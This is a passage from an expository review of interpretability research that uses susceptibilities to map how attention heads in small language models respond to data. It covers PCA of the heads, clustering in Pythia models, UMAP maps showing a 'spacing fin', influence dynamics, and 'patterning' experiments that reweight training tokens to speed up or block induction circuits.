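They interpret PC1 as word segmentation because it separates the ends of words from their beginnings. Per-token susceptibilities had very little correlation with per-token loss, which is evidence against PC1 just measuring how predictable a token is, even though word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets are often easy to guess.

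PC2 is the strongest result. It has positive loadings on the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, and the current-token head 0:5, which Baker and colleagues count as part of the induction circuit. Every other head has a negative loading. They found the same split between the induction circuit and the other heads in three more networks trained from different random seeds, where the circuit consists of different heads. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so repeated agreement is unlikely to be luck.

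PC3 matches the known bracket heads less closely. Head 1:4 also has a positive loading, and its role is unclear. Wang and colleagues found that it helps complete verb-particle phrases and the slashes in web addresses, which Baker and colleagues suggest could count as a loose kind of bracketing.

They interpret PC2 to mean that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. This holds only relative to the average head. In the invented example, the induction head has a value of 0.8 on the repeated sequence, which is positive and would count as suppression on its own. It seems to express the pattern only because the other head's value is higher. Similarly, in the real network, the values of the second-layer multigram heads shift upward for induction patterns on text from patents, but so do those of the induction head 1:6, to a lesser extent. PCA is therefore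 stronger evidence that these heads respond differently to repetition than that one group promotes it and the other suppresses it.

### Why the useful part is so small

If all the heads in a layer have about the same loading on PC1, then PC1's share of the variance implies an average correlation between the heads' responses of about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second. Part of this correlation may come from the whole-network average that all the estimates share.

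A pattern can be important even if it explains little of the variance. PCA ranks patterns by how much they vary across the sampled tokens, so a circuit that matters for a minority of tokens will rank low. PC2 accounts for 39% of the variance left after removing PC1 in the first layer, and 45% in the second. But the common rule of keeping enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance would have discarded the induction circuit.

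Such small differences could also be noise. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten independent draws of tokens, and the loadings changed little. The result therefore depends little on which tokens they drew, but this doesn't test for errors in the sampling of weights. The agreement across seeds is better evidence against noise, because random errors wouldn't keep picking out the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues also ran PCA on susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints, and PC2 again separated the second-layer multigram heads from the induction heads. This is only a partial check, since the response to a dataset is an average of responses to tokens.

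*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that susceptibilities are averages over a local posterior. They don't involve repeated continuations of training, so researchers have no variability between continuations to compare with the differences between checkpoints. A stable response matrix therefore doesn't show that the network would respond the same way each time if training continued.

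### Does the response depend on more than the token?

Several other checks suggest that per-token susceptibilities contain real information. For example, the average susceptibility rises with the length of the preceding text, most steeply for the second-layer multigram heads. This fits those heads' response to repetition, because a longer text contains more earlier pairs that can recur, though Baker and colleagues say they don't have a full explanation.

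A head's susceptibilities for the same token can also fall into two distinct groups. In scientific papers, head 0:0 has positive susceptibilities for the token "to" when it is an ordinary English word and negative ones when it is part of a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The susceptibilities of head 1:7 similarly separate slashes in web addresses from slashes between alternatives. Susceptibilities therefore depend on context as well as on which token comes next.

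A head's susceptibilities to individual tokens can also help explain its response to a whole dataset. Head 0:1 has an unusually negative response to GitHub code. Baker and colleagues compared it with head 0:0 on about 163,000 tokens of code, including about 43,000 spaces. The average susceptibility to a space was −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. This difference accounts for about 17,000 of the gap of 60,000 between the two heads' total negative susceptibilities, so spaces explain an important part of the gap but not most of it.

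The near-zero correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects, mentioned earlier, is harder to interpret. The two methods may provide different information, or susceptibilities may have only a weak connection to what a head causes the network to do. One passage of legal text supports the first reading, because the positive susceptibilities of head 1:4 clearly mark repeated sequences there and its ablation effects do not.

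The low correlation doesn't show whether susceptibilities and ablation agree about single tokens, because so much of each head's response is shared. Suppose the remaining 0.86% of the variance in a second-layer head tracked its ablation effects perfectly and the shared part didn't track them at all. The correlation would still be only about 0.09, the square root of 0.0086. For a first-layer head, it would be 0.22. A fairer test would subtract what all the heads share and compare the rest with ablation. Susceptibilities do agree with ablation about which heads belong together, since Wang and colleagues had used ablation to identify the multigram heads. There is no comparable evidence of agreement about single tokens.

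### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

Baker and colleagues don't expect PCA to be enough for larger models, which handle many more patterns than a few principal components can separate. Gordon and colleagues used clustering instead. They measured how 32 components of Pythia-14M, a language model with about 14 million weights, responded to 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, which gave them 780,000 rows of data. They sampled using the RMSProp version of SGLD, with nβ = 3 and γ = 300.

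Their method looks for groups of rows that are close to one another and well separated from the rest:

1. Standardize each column, then subtract each row's mean. This removes most of the response that all components share.
2. Link each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar rows, and give closer pairs stronger links.
3. Pick a random starting token and rank the tokens around it by how often a random walk along the links would visit them. At each step, the walk has a 0.1% chance of jumping back to the start.
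4. Cut the ranking where the tokens above the cut have the lowest conductance, which is roughly the share of their links that lead out of the group.
5. Discard the group if it has fewer than 20 tokens or takes in nearly everything the walk reached. Otherwise, save it as a cluster.
6. Set aside the tokens already dealt with, and repeat from step 3 until less than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

If the links attached to a group have a total strength of 100, and the ones that lead outside account for 20 of that, the group's conductance is 0.2. A random group has a conductance close to 1 because nearly all its links lead outside.

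The procedure found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk that marks italics fall into different clusters, as do the opening brackets in "f(x)" and in "(a)" before a multiple-choice answer. Other clusters group different tokens, such as the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign, or "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Even the more abstract clusters are fairly simple. Many concern punctuation, indentation or fixed phrases such as "United States".

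Gordon and colleagues also describe chains of clusters that follow the order of a document. Web pages, for example, have separate clusters for the bracket that opens a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the start of the matching closing tag. They suggest that such chains correspond to parts of the network that work together, but the clusters alone don't show that any component passes information to another.

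Gordon and colleagues' clusters also give little information about which component is involved, because the clustering uses all 32 values in a row at once and the labels describe only the tokens. Baker and colleagues linked groups of heads to a few patterns, while Gordon and colleagues found hundreds of patterns but did not trace each one to particular components.

To test whether the clusters depend on the local posterior, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, so that the weights varied as plain Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. The components' responses became more alike, with PC1 accounting for 87% of the variance instead of 71%. The number of clusters fell to 288, and their average size fell from 976 tokens to 567. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The posterior therefore makes a difference, but noise that doesn't depend on the loss still produced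 more than half as many clusters, so finding a cluster isn't in itself evidence that the posterior was needed.

**Larger models.** Gordon and colleagues then calculated the conductance of the same 510 groups of tokens from the susceptibilities of five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights. It was well below 1 in every model, so the groups remained recognizable. Clustering tokens directly by each larger model's susceptibilities gave only 241 to 358 clusters, although these models should respond to more patterns. Gordon and colleagues list harder sampling, noisier distances and overlapping patterns as possible reasons. Sampling is plausible, since Ji and colleagues found that standard SGLD moved the weights of Pythia-1B far from the checkpoint. All the Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so their agreement is little evidence about models trained on other data.

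### How good are the labels and the matches?

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. One cluster is labeled "Not clear", and another has no description.

To check how well the clusters fit their labels, Gordon and colleagues drew 30 examples from each of twelve clusters. They picked some of the clusters at random and others for variety or as examples of grammar or meaning. In seven of the twelve, including all the randomly chosen ones, more than 90% of the examples fitted the label. The scoring was slightly generous because it could leave out uncertain cases. For example, a cluster of dashes scored 93% when 25 examples fitted, 2 did not and 3 were uncertain. The result is encouraging, but the check covered only twelve of the 510 clusters.

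This check also doesn't test whether a label describes what distinguishes its cluster from the others. Two clusters have almost identical labels for the letter B in a citation code in medical papers, and several others are labelled as the word "and" in various settings. These labels may be accurate but still miss the difference the network responds to.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders provides a check that doesn't rely on labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. No such features were available for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used ones from three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer. For up to 30 examples from a cluster, they compared each feature's activity at the token in question with its activity on the surrounding tokens, in a window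 of up to 60 tokens. A feature counted as active if its value at the token was in the top tenth of its values in that window and was at least 0.1. It matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the examples.

By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. The matched features were usually active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. For the cluster of "True" and "False" as answers to mathematics problems, the matched feature was active on 90% of the cluster's tokens and 0.2% of tokens from other clusters.

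The matches aren't one-to-one. Four of the clusters labelled as "and" match the same feature. Another feature is listed as the match for the word "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem, for a LaTeX command and for an office code in email addresses. Gordon and colleagues caution that the match rate shows consistency between the methods, not a correspondence between individual clusters and features. The 50.8% rate is also hard to judge without a comparison, because there were more than 98,000 features to choose from, and a group made by collecting every occurrence of one token might often have a match too. A cluster without a match isn't necessarily spurious, because a sparse autoencoder may represent the cluster's tokens with several overlapping features.

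### What the sample can't reveal

Researchers can only find patterns that occur in the data they use as probes. If a component had specialized in chess notation but the sample contained none, no row of the response matrix would show it. The component might still respond to something similar, such as numbered lists, and a reader would then mislabel it.

Rare patterns can also be missed. A pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear about eight times among the 780,000 that Gordon and colleagues used, too few for a cluster of 20. Their sample also gave every source the same quota, so general web text makes up only 7.7% of their tokens, compared with about 18% of the Pile. A large share of their clusters come from another of these sources, automatically generated mathematics problems. The number of clusters for a kind of data is therefore a poor measure of how much of the network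 is devoted to it.

Adding more sources makes omissions less likely, but someone still has to say what the tokens in a group have in common. Baker and colleagues did this by counting six patterns they had defined in advance, so they would have described a principal component in terms of those six even if it reflected some other property. A good description also doesn't show that training on the described data would change the component. *Patterning* uses the response matrix to choose data that would, so retraining can test that claim.

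## Do susceptibilities show when a structure forms?

Susceptibilities change during training at about the times when known structures form. In most experiments so far, though, the researchers already knew which structure they were looking for and chose the measurement to match. A measurement dates a transition on its own only if researchers can read the time from its curve, without also using a score for the new capability. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Embryology of a Language Model*, where they noticed a structure for handling runs of spaces in plots of per-token susceptibilities.

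### Mapping tokens by how the heads respond

They used the two-layer transformer from the earlier studies and took 260,000 tokens in context, 20,000 from each of 13 datasets. For each token, they estimated the susceptibility of all sixteen heads, which gave a list of sixteen numbers. They then used UMAP to turn each list into a point in three dimensions. UMAP finds the tokens with the most similar lists (45 neighbours for each token here) and places the points so that neighbours end up close together. The published pictures are flat views of this map.

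They drew the map at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. These checkpoints fall roughly at the ends of stages LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5, which Hoogland and colleagues had found from the LLC curve. The maps therefore show what the stages look like but can't be evidence for where the stages begin and end.

At every checkpoint the points form a long, thin shape, because the heads respond so similarly. PC1 accounts for 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. The researchers coloured each point by its token pattern, such as word endings, repeated sequences or spaces. The colours are mixed at step 900 but form bands by the end, and the researchers call the shape a "rainbow serpent".

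The induction circuit appears as a thickening of this body. At step 9,000, repeated sequences and word endings are mixed across its width, but by step 17,500 they lie on opposite sides. The width roughly follows PC2, the pattern that Baker and colleagues linked to the induction circuit. Among the induction tokens, PC2's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between the two checkpoints, so UMAP didn't create the thickening.

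Two pictures 8,500 steps apart can't date a transition closely, so Wang, Baker and colleagues averaged each head's susceptibilities over all tokens of one pattern and plotted the averages throughout training. For induction patterns, the averages stay small and negative until about step 2,000, then rise slowly, then rapidly from sometime before step 10,000. K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads also grows from about step 2,000, and its slope changes near step 8,500. The attention scores of the induction heads change later, mostly during LM4. The susceptibilities thus seem to respond to the circuit's preparation as well as to its completion.

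A circuit may not form at a single moment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads. Together, their contributions produced a sharp change in the network's performance, although no single head changed sharply. A slow rise in the heads' curves and an abrupt gain in capability can therefore be part of the same transition.

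For induction, then, the susceptibilities match a history that was already known. The averaged curves also depend on a definition of induction patterns, which required knowing beforehand that repetition mattered.

### The spacing fin

Wang, Baker and colleagues next looked for other large changes in the pictures. The clearest involved spacing tokens, such as spaces and newlines. Near the start of training, these are spread evenly along the body. From about step 1,000, their average susceptibility falls and they drift toward one end. By step 9,000, a cluster of them has separated from the body. One end of the cluster has reattached by step 17,500, and both ends are attached by the end of training, so the cluster sticks out like a fin.

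This "spacing fin" consists of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, typically spaces in a long run. Farther out along the fin, the runs are longer on average, and some tokens at the rim come after hundreds of spaces. The heads' average susceptibilities also change with the length of the run, so the trend doesn't depend on UMAP.

Wang, Baker and colleagues suggest that the network develops a structure, possibly spread across many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them. The evidence seems too weak to show that the network counts. The response might vary with the length of a run of spaces because some heads average over recent tokens, or because another space becomes easier to predict as the run continues. They don't test whether the network's predictions depend on the number of spaces, and they say they lack a complete explanation of the mechanism. *Patterning*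 reports stunting the fin by changing the training data, which is some evidence that the fin reflects that data.

The fin is still the best example of researchers using susceptibilities to find something they hadn't set out to find, though they had some prior knowledge, because spacing was already one of the patterns in the colour key. It is also unclear when the fin formed. The fall from step 1,000 is for all spacing tokens, and the cluster could have separated at any point between the pictures at steps 900 and 9,000. There is no independent score for how well the network handles runs of spaces that could confirm the date.

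The three networks trained from other random seeds have the same overall shape as the original. Similar patterns collect in similar places, the averaged curves have similar shapes, and all the networks develop a spacing fin. However, the fin's cluster separates from the body in only the original network and one of the others, so this separation is not a dependable sign of a stage. The researchers used the same four checkpoints for every network, even though the stage boundaries differ slightly, and they did not investigate the cause of the difference in separation.

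### What the pictures can distort

A flat map of lists of sixteen numbers generally has to get some distances wrong. On a page, at most three points can all be equally far apart, but in three dimensions four can, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and in sixteen dimensions seventeen can. UMAP prioritises keeping neighbours together, so distances across the map are unreliable. It also tends to make dense and sparse regions look about equally dense.

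Biologists use UMAP to map cells by their gene activity, but they disagree about how useful these maps are. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that the maps are counterproductive for exploring data, because reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that this conclusion rests on unsuitable measures of quality. They agree that the maps don't preserve distances, but argue that the maps can be informative, based on measures of whether neighbours and classes stay together. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists three known faults: exaggerated differences between clusters, lost differences in density, and paths between groups that don't exist in the data.

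The gap around the spacing cluster at step 9,000 could be exaggerated in this way. To guard against artefacts, Wang, Baker and colleagues redrew the maps with neighbourhoods from 15 tokens to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any feature that wasn't visible in every version. This is a good check that a feature doesn't depend on one setting, but it can't rule out a distortion that occurs at every setting.

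The check also doesn't make sizes on the map meaningful. In a plot of the first three principal components, which hold 98.4% of the variance at the end of training, the fin's tokens form a dense cluster inside the body instead of sticking out from it. The researchers infer that the information separating the fin lies in the remaining 1.6%. Ordinary PCA plots would have missed the fin, which is a reason to use UMAP, but the fin's prominence on the map is a poor measure of its share of the network's response. The averaged curves are more reliable than the plots for dating a change.

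### Choosing a physical quantity to vary

When a network learns from a physical system, researchers can ask how it responds to a change in a physical quantity. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues do this without a separate probe dataset. They choose a function ψ that assigns a number to each state x of the system, and define

q_h(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(hψ(x))

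At h = 0 this is the original distribution q. A positive h gives more weight to states with a high ψ. For example, if half the states have ψ = 1 and the other half ψ = 0, setting h to 0.1 raises the first half's share from 50% to 52.5%.

At h = 0, the probability of a state changes at the rate q(x) · (ψ(x) − E[ψ]). The average loss therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between ψ and the loss over the data. Putting this into the earlier formula for the susceptibility gives, for large n,

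χ = −Cov_w(φ, Cov_x(ψ(x), ℓ(x, w)))

The inner covariance is over states, and it is positive if the network with weights w does worse on states with a high ψ. The outer covariance is over the local posterior, as before.

The choice of ψ determines what the susceptibility χ measures. If ψ is the total force of all collisions, χ measures the response to more violent collisions, and if ψ is the average speed, χ measures the response to faster motion. These responses may be hard to separate, because fast particles also collide harder. The method also can't reveal a response to states missing from the data, since multiplying a probability of zero by exp(hψ) leaves it at zero. Trying several functions takes little extra computation, because the same weight samples can be used for all of them.

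**Learning to handle collisions.** Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues tested this on a simulated granular material made of 64 round particles that fall and collide in a box. A transformer with about 433,000 weights learned to predict the state of the particles a short time later. Collisions are the main difficulty, so the researchers chose the total collision force as ψ. In this network each particle has its own residual stream, and only attention heads can pass information between particles. Their observable was therefore the loss as the weights of all the attention heads vary.

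Early in training, the susceptibility was positive, so data with more collisions would have raised the average of this loss. The researchers take this to mean that the heads had not yet learned to handle collisions. Later the susceptibility quickly became negative as the prediction error on colliding particles fell rapidly. When all the network's weights varied, the susceptibility stayed flat and had no clear sign change. As with the LLC of the multigram heads, restricting the measurement to a component revealed a change that was not visible in the whole-network measurement.

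A sign change is convenient for dating a capability because nobody has to choose a threshold. But the researchers already knew which capability they wanted to date and built ψ around it. The error on colliding particles also showed when the network acquired that capability, and it is much simpler to compute. The susceptibility adds evidence that the attention heads were involved, which was already likely given the architecture. Because it treats all 32 heads as one component, it doesn't identify which heads changed.

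### A signal hidden by easier predictions

The percolation experiment shows how a susceptibility can follow something other than the capability of interest. Each state is a 16 × 16 grid whose sites are either occupied or empty. A grid percolates if a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from the bottom row to the top. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues filled each site independently with probability h and kept only the grids that percolated. They didn't need to introduce a parameter because h is already a parameter of the data.

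They trained a transformer with about 15 million weights for 262,144 steps on an even mixture of values of h from 0.35 to 0.6. The transformer received h as an input, read the grid row by row from the bottom, and predicted whether each next site was occupied. At most sites, either answer is compatible with percolation, and the network mainly has to get the probability right. Other sites are *critical*, meaning that, given the sites already seen, the grid can't percolate unless they are occupied. To test a site, we can empty it, leave all earlier sites unchanged and fill every later one. The site is critical if the resulting grid doesn't percolate.

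Let K be the number of occupied sites in a grid. For large n, the susceptibility to a small increase in h is

χ(h) = −Cov_w(φ, Cov_x(K, ℓ)) / (h(1 − h))

K has the same role here as ψ in the granular experiment. The observable φ is the loss on grids generated with a given h, and all the weights vary. At each h and checkpoint, the researchers ran twelve sampling chains of 10,240 steps and kept the last 512 steps of each.

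This plain susceptibility was negative for h below about 0.475, the average h in the training mixture, and positive above it. Early in training, moving h toward that average would have lowered the average loss, because the network was best adapted to the middle of the range. The susceptibility faded toward zero at every h as training went on, which shows the network becoming calibrated across the whole range. The researchers point out that this pattern reflects the mixture and is not specific to percolation.

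To isolate percolation, they kept only the losses at critical sites in the inner covariance, which works because the loss is a sum over sites and covariance is linear. The masked susceptibility was positive at every h, largest for small h, and also faded during training. They took this to mean that grids with a small h make it easier for the network to improve by learning about percolation. This is plausible because a sparse grid that percolates has few alternative paths to the top, so more of its occupied sites should be critical.

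The researchers tested this interpretation by training new networks on mixtures weighted by exp(αh), where a negative α favours small h and a positive α favours large h. To test each network, they gave it the first eight rows of a grid, had it generate the other eight, and measured the height of the tallest cluster, averaged over 16,384 grids from the even mixture. A network that always produced percolating grids would score 16. As predicted, networks learned percolation faster with a negative α and more slowly with a positive one.

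The researchers also checked whether simpler diagnostics would have led to the same prediction:

| Diagnostic | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss at each h | Doesn't rise or fall consistently with h |
| Size of the loss gradient at each h | Noisy, with no consistent order |
| Dot product of that gradient with the gradient of the loss at critical sites | Consistently ordered by h, but changes sign twice while the network learns percolation |

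The dot product measures whether a small training step on data with a given h would also improve predictions at critical sites. Like the masked susceptibility, it requires knowing which sites are critical, and it was the only one of the simpler diagnostics to order the values of h consistently. The mask may therefore account for much of the consistent ordering. A fairer comparison would include the loss at critical sites alone, or just the number of critical sites at each h.

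The retraining is good evidence that the masked susceptibility can indicate which data help with a known capability. It doesn't test whether the susceptibility can show when that capability forms, since the researchers used cluster heights to track the learning of percolation. They also had to know what makes a site critical before they could separate percolation from calibration, and they wouldn't have known to look there from the plain curve. They chose the sampler's settings by checking that the chains were stable, but did not systematically study how the results depend on those settings.

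### Influence that changes sign

The influence functions introduced earlier measure how giving one example more weight affects the loss on another. The influence of example i on example j is −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j), so a negative value means that giving i more weight lowers the loss on j. These influences can also change during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) predicts that an example's influence can peak or reverse at a transition.

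Suppose the posterior is split between an old solution, with probability 1 − π, and a new one, with probability π. Write Δ_i and Δ_j for the differences in average loss between the solutions on the two examples. The covariance is then

average covariance within each solution + π(1 − π) · Δ_i · Δ_j

The last term is largest when π = 1/2. If the new solution lowers both losses by 1, this term is 0.25 at π = 1/2 and about 0.05 at π = 0.05. If it lowers one loss by 1 and raises the other by 1, the term is −0.25 at π = 1/2, and each example raises the loss on the other. A peak should therefore identify the examples on which the two solutions differ most.

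This derivation needs a posterior that covers both solutions. In practice, the sampler stays close to one checkpoint and may never reach the second solution. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that Bayesian learning differs from gradient descent, so the prediction needs testing on trained networks.

The test case is a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. It first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally similar animals such as dogs and cats. While the network is learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" improves its performance on "sparrow". Once it starts to separate mammals from birds, "dog" worsens its performance on "sparrow", and this effect peaks around the time when the internal representations of mammals and birds diverge.

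The researchers retrained the network without one example and compared the losses on the others throughout training, which gave similar curves. The agreement is partly due to selection, because they showed the curves from the sampler settings that correlated best with retraining. They also derived the influence mathematically, which is possible for such a simple network, and found the same pattern.

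A more direct test of timing was to remove "dog" for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different points in training. The removal harmed the learning of "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. These epochs match the low and high points of the influence curve. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier. This is the clearest evidence that such a curve can show when an example matters, but it comes from a network whose learning stages were already well understood.

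Lee and colleagues then measured influence between kinds of tokens in the language model Pythia-14M. Opening and closing delimiters helped each other very early in training, but the relationship soon reversed. Influence between induction tokens began strengthening at about step 128 and appeared to peak around step 30,000. The researchers compared this timing with earlier work on when Pythia models form the induction circuit. The public checkpoints were too far apart to follow the change closely, so they trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps.

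The test for induction in the new network used sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared a token, so repetition was the only thing they had in common. The sampler ran on ordinary text and used these sequences only to record losses. At one point in training, losses on the repeated tokens suddenly became much more correlated across sequences, but losses on the first halves did not.

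This influence curve shows the transition without requiring us to examine any attention head, but the sequences were designed for induction, so it can't be used to find an unknown structure. It also gave no advance warning, since the induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before the correlation did. Because all the weights varied during sampling, the curve shows when the transition happened but not which component changed.

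Lee and colleagues tested whether the timing of extra weight on induction tokens matters. Using a separate transformer with 3 million parameters, they trained one network normally and five with the loss on induction tokens multiplied by four during a 500-step window, which was different for each network. The ordinary network formed induction heads at around step 7,000. Extra weight at steps 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 delayed or disrupted their formation, while extra weight at 2,000–2,500 made little difference to when they formed. At 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500, it made the induction score rise rapidly. Lee and colleagues expected extra weight to help most when influence between induction tokens was becoming more negative fastest, which in the ordinary network was during these later windows.

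The result supports using influence to choose when to intervene, but all the networks started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. A simpler possible explanation is that the later windows were closer to the time when the heads would have formed anyway. One could have found that time from the ordinary network's induction score, without any sampling.

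## Does changing the indicated data change the structure?

The induction heads respond to repeated sequences differently from the other heads, but that alone doesn't show that repeated sequences caused them to form. Retraining is a stronger test because its result could contradict that claim. If repeated sequences cause the induction circuit to form, it should form sooner in a new network trained with more weight on them, and late or never in one trained without them.

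In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet turn this test into a method. They choose a change they want in a network's structure, use susceptibilities to work out which data should produce it, and train new networks on the altered data.

### From a desired change to a change in the data

Let μ be the list of posterior averages of the observables, with one entry per component. Turn the response matrix on its side, so that χ has a row for each component and a column for each kind of data. If dh lists small shares by which the data shift toward each kind, the averages change by

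dμ = nβ · χ · dh

Wang and Murfet fix the dμ they want and solve for dh. A network has few components and the data contain very many tokens, so many different data changes usually give the same dμ. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse χ† picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

dh = (1/nβ) · χ† · dμ

If no data change gives exactly dμ, the formula comes as close as it can.

Singular value decomposition splits χ into modes, each of which pairs a pattern of data with a pattern of components and has a strength σ. Changing the data along one pattern moves the components along the paired pattern, in proportion to σ. To find the data change that would produce a given movement of the components, the pseudo-inverse divides the movement along each mode by that mode's σ and adds the results.

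Suppose an induction head and a multigram head have one weight each, x and y, and the training loss is ½x² + ½y². On repeated sequences the loss is ½(3.4x² + 2.6y²), and on word endings it is ½(2.6x² + 3.4y²). To keep things simple, let each head's observable be nβ times its own term in the training loss, and set γ to zero. Both averages start at 0.5. The earlier formula for a quadratic loss, −(b − a)/(2a), gives the change in each average per unit of data added:

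| | Repeated sequences | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Multigram head | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Say we want to lower the induction head's average by 0.02 and leave the multigram head's alone. With h₁ for repeated sequences and h₂ for word endings, we need

1.2h₁ + 0.8h₂ = 0.02

0.8h₁ + 1.2h₂ = 0

The solution is h₁ = 0.03 and h₂ = −0.02, so we add 3% repeated sequences and take away 2% word endings.

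This matrix has a strong mode with σ = 2, in which both heads move together, and a weak one with σ = 0.4, in which they move apart. Most of the data change goes into the weak mode, so errors in its σ affect the result a lot. If the sampler had returned 1.1 and 0.9 instead of 1.2 and 0.8, we would have estimated the weak mode's σ as 0.2. We would then add 5.5% repeated sequences and remove 4.5% word endings, which would actually lower the first average by 0.03 and raise the second by 0.01.

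Elliott and Murfet recommend a ridge correction, which multiplies by σ/(σ² + λ) instead of dividing by σ. With λ = 0.04, the multiplier for the misjudged mode drops from 5 to 2.5. However, the correction makes the change fall short when the estimate was right.

**Larger changes.** In this example we can also calculate the exact response. The induction head's average is 0.5/(1 + 2.4h₁ + 1.6h₂), which we can compare with what we asked for:

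| Change requested | Repeated sequences | Word endings | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | +3% | −2% | −0.019 |
| −0.2 | +30% | −20% | −0.143 |
| +0.2 | −30% | +20% | +0.333 |

The small request works almost perfectly, but the larger ones miss by 29% in one direction and 67% in the other. If we request +0.5, the denominator reaches zero and the data no longer constrain the weight. A large request may also be impossible, because we can't remove word endings equal to 20% of the data if they make up only 10% of it.

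The derivation also doesn't cover retraining. It describes how the posterior around one trained network responds to a change in the data, while a retrained network starts from random weights and follows gradient descent. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two a hypothesis and count their experiments as evidence for it.

### Speeding up and blocking the induction circuit

The main language-model experiment used the same two-layer architecture as the earlier studies. Baker and colleagues had found that PC2 pairs the induction circuit with induction patterns in the text. If the target is PC2's pattern of heads, the pseudo-inverse returns PC2's pattern of tokens.

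Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of all sixteen heads in the original network, on enough text for about 4,000 training steps, and gave each token a PC2 score. Induction patterns get strongly negative scores. In one biology abstract, the tokens with the most negative scores were pieces of rare technical terms, but only from each term's second appearance onward.

They then multiplied the loss on each token by a weight. Tokens with a score above 0 kept a weight of 1, tokens with a score below −2 got a weight a, and the weight changed linearly between those scores. The text stayed the same, so a token with zero weight still served as context for later ones. The networks trained on this text for several passes, up to about step 20,000, well past the point where the circuit usually forms.

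Wang and Murfet trained four networks for each of four values of a. The networks with a = 1 are the control, since they saw the same repeated text with no reweighting. The last column comes from one network for each value of a.

| Weight a | Induction heads | PC2's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier than in the control | 2.88% |
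| 4 | Form earlier than in the control; often three | 2.16% |

They tracked the circuit with Olsson and colleagues' attention scores, which don't involve susceptibilities. When induction patterns had extra weight, the scores for induction heads rose earlier and ended higher, and the scores for previous-token heads behaved similarly. When induction patterns had zero weight, the heads' average susceptibility to them was about a tenth of its usual size.

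This is good evidence that the selected tokens help cause the circuit to form, because the networks differ in how much weight those tokens get. The evidence is clearer for acceleration than for delay. Wang and Murfet show the timing as curves and don't report how many steps it shifted. They didn't test weights between 0 and 1, so they have no case in which the circuit formed normally but late. In a run of 20,000 steps, a very long delay would look the same as complete prevention.

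The intervention was also cruder than the one the formula prescribes. The formula would lower the weight of tokens at the positive end of PC2, many of them word endings, but the researchers left their weight at 1. Weights of 0 and 4 are also large changes. The researchers used the susceptibilities to choose which tokens to reweight, but chose the new weights by hand.

Reweighting the data affected more than the induction circuit. With zero weight on induction patterns, the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. All three reweighted networks whose loss Wang and Murfet plotted did worse on the original data than the control, and the one with zero weight did worst. PC2's share of the variance was lower with a = 4 than in the control, so it isn't a simple measure of the circuit's strength.

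Retraining also doesn't confirm that "induction patterns" is the right description of what the tokens have in common. The weights are assigned to individual tokens, so the networks would have turned out the same whatever the researchers had called the pattern. To test the description, they would have to write a rule for it, reweight the tokens that fit the rule, and see whether the effect is the same.

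That experiment would also show whether the susceptibilities were needed. Baker and colleagues already had a rule for induction patterns that takes almost no computation to apply. Wang and Murfet compare their weights with no reweighting, but not with weights from such a rule or weights given to random tokens. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, or about 500 times the computation used to train the network. Wang and Murfet suggest reducing this by training a second model to predict susceptibilities.

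### Removing one fin and growing another

In two further experiments, Wang and Murfet tried to change the fins in the UMAP pictures by changing the data. They designed the changes by hand after looking at the pictures, without using the pseudo-inverse, so the experiments test whether changing the data changes the pictures, not whether the formula identifies the right data.

To limit the growth of the spacing fin, the researchers replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space, and every run of spaces that ended in newlines with a single newline. They trained a network on this text and then drew its map using the original text, which still contains long runs. The tokens that had formed the fin moved toward the tail of the body and spread out. The new network's loss was slightly higher than the original network's on the original text, but nearly identical on text without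 the runs. The change seems to have mostly harmed predictions on long runs of spaces, although the heads' responses to numbers changed too.

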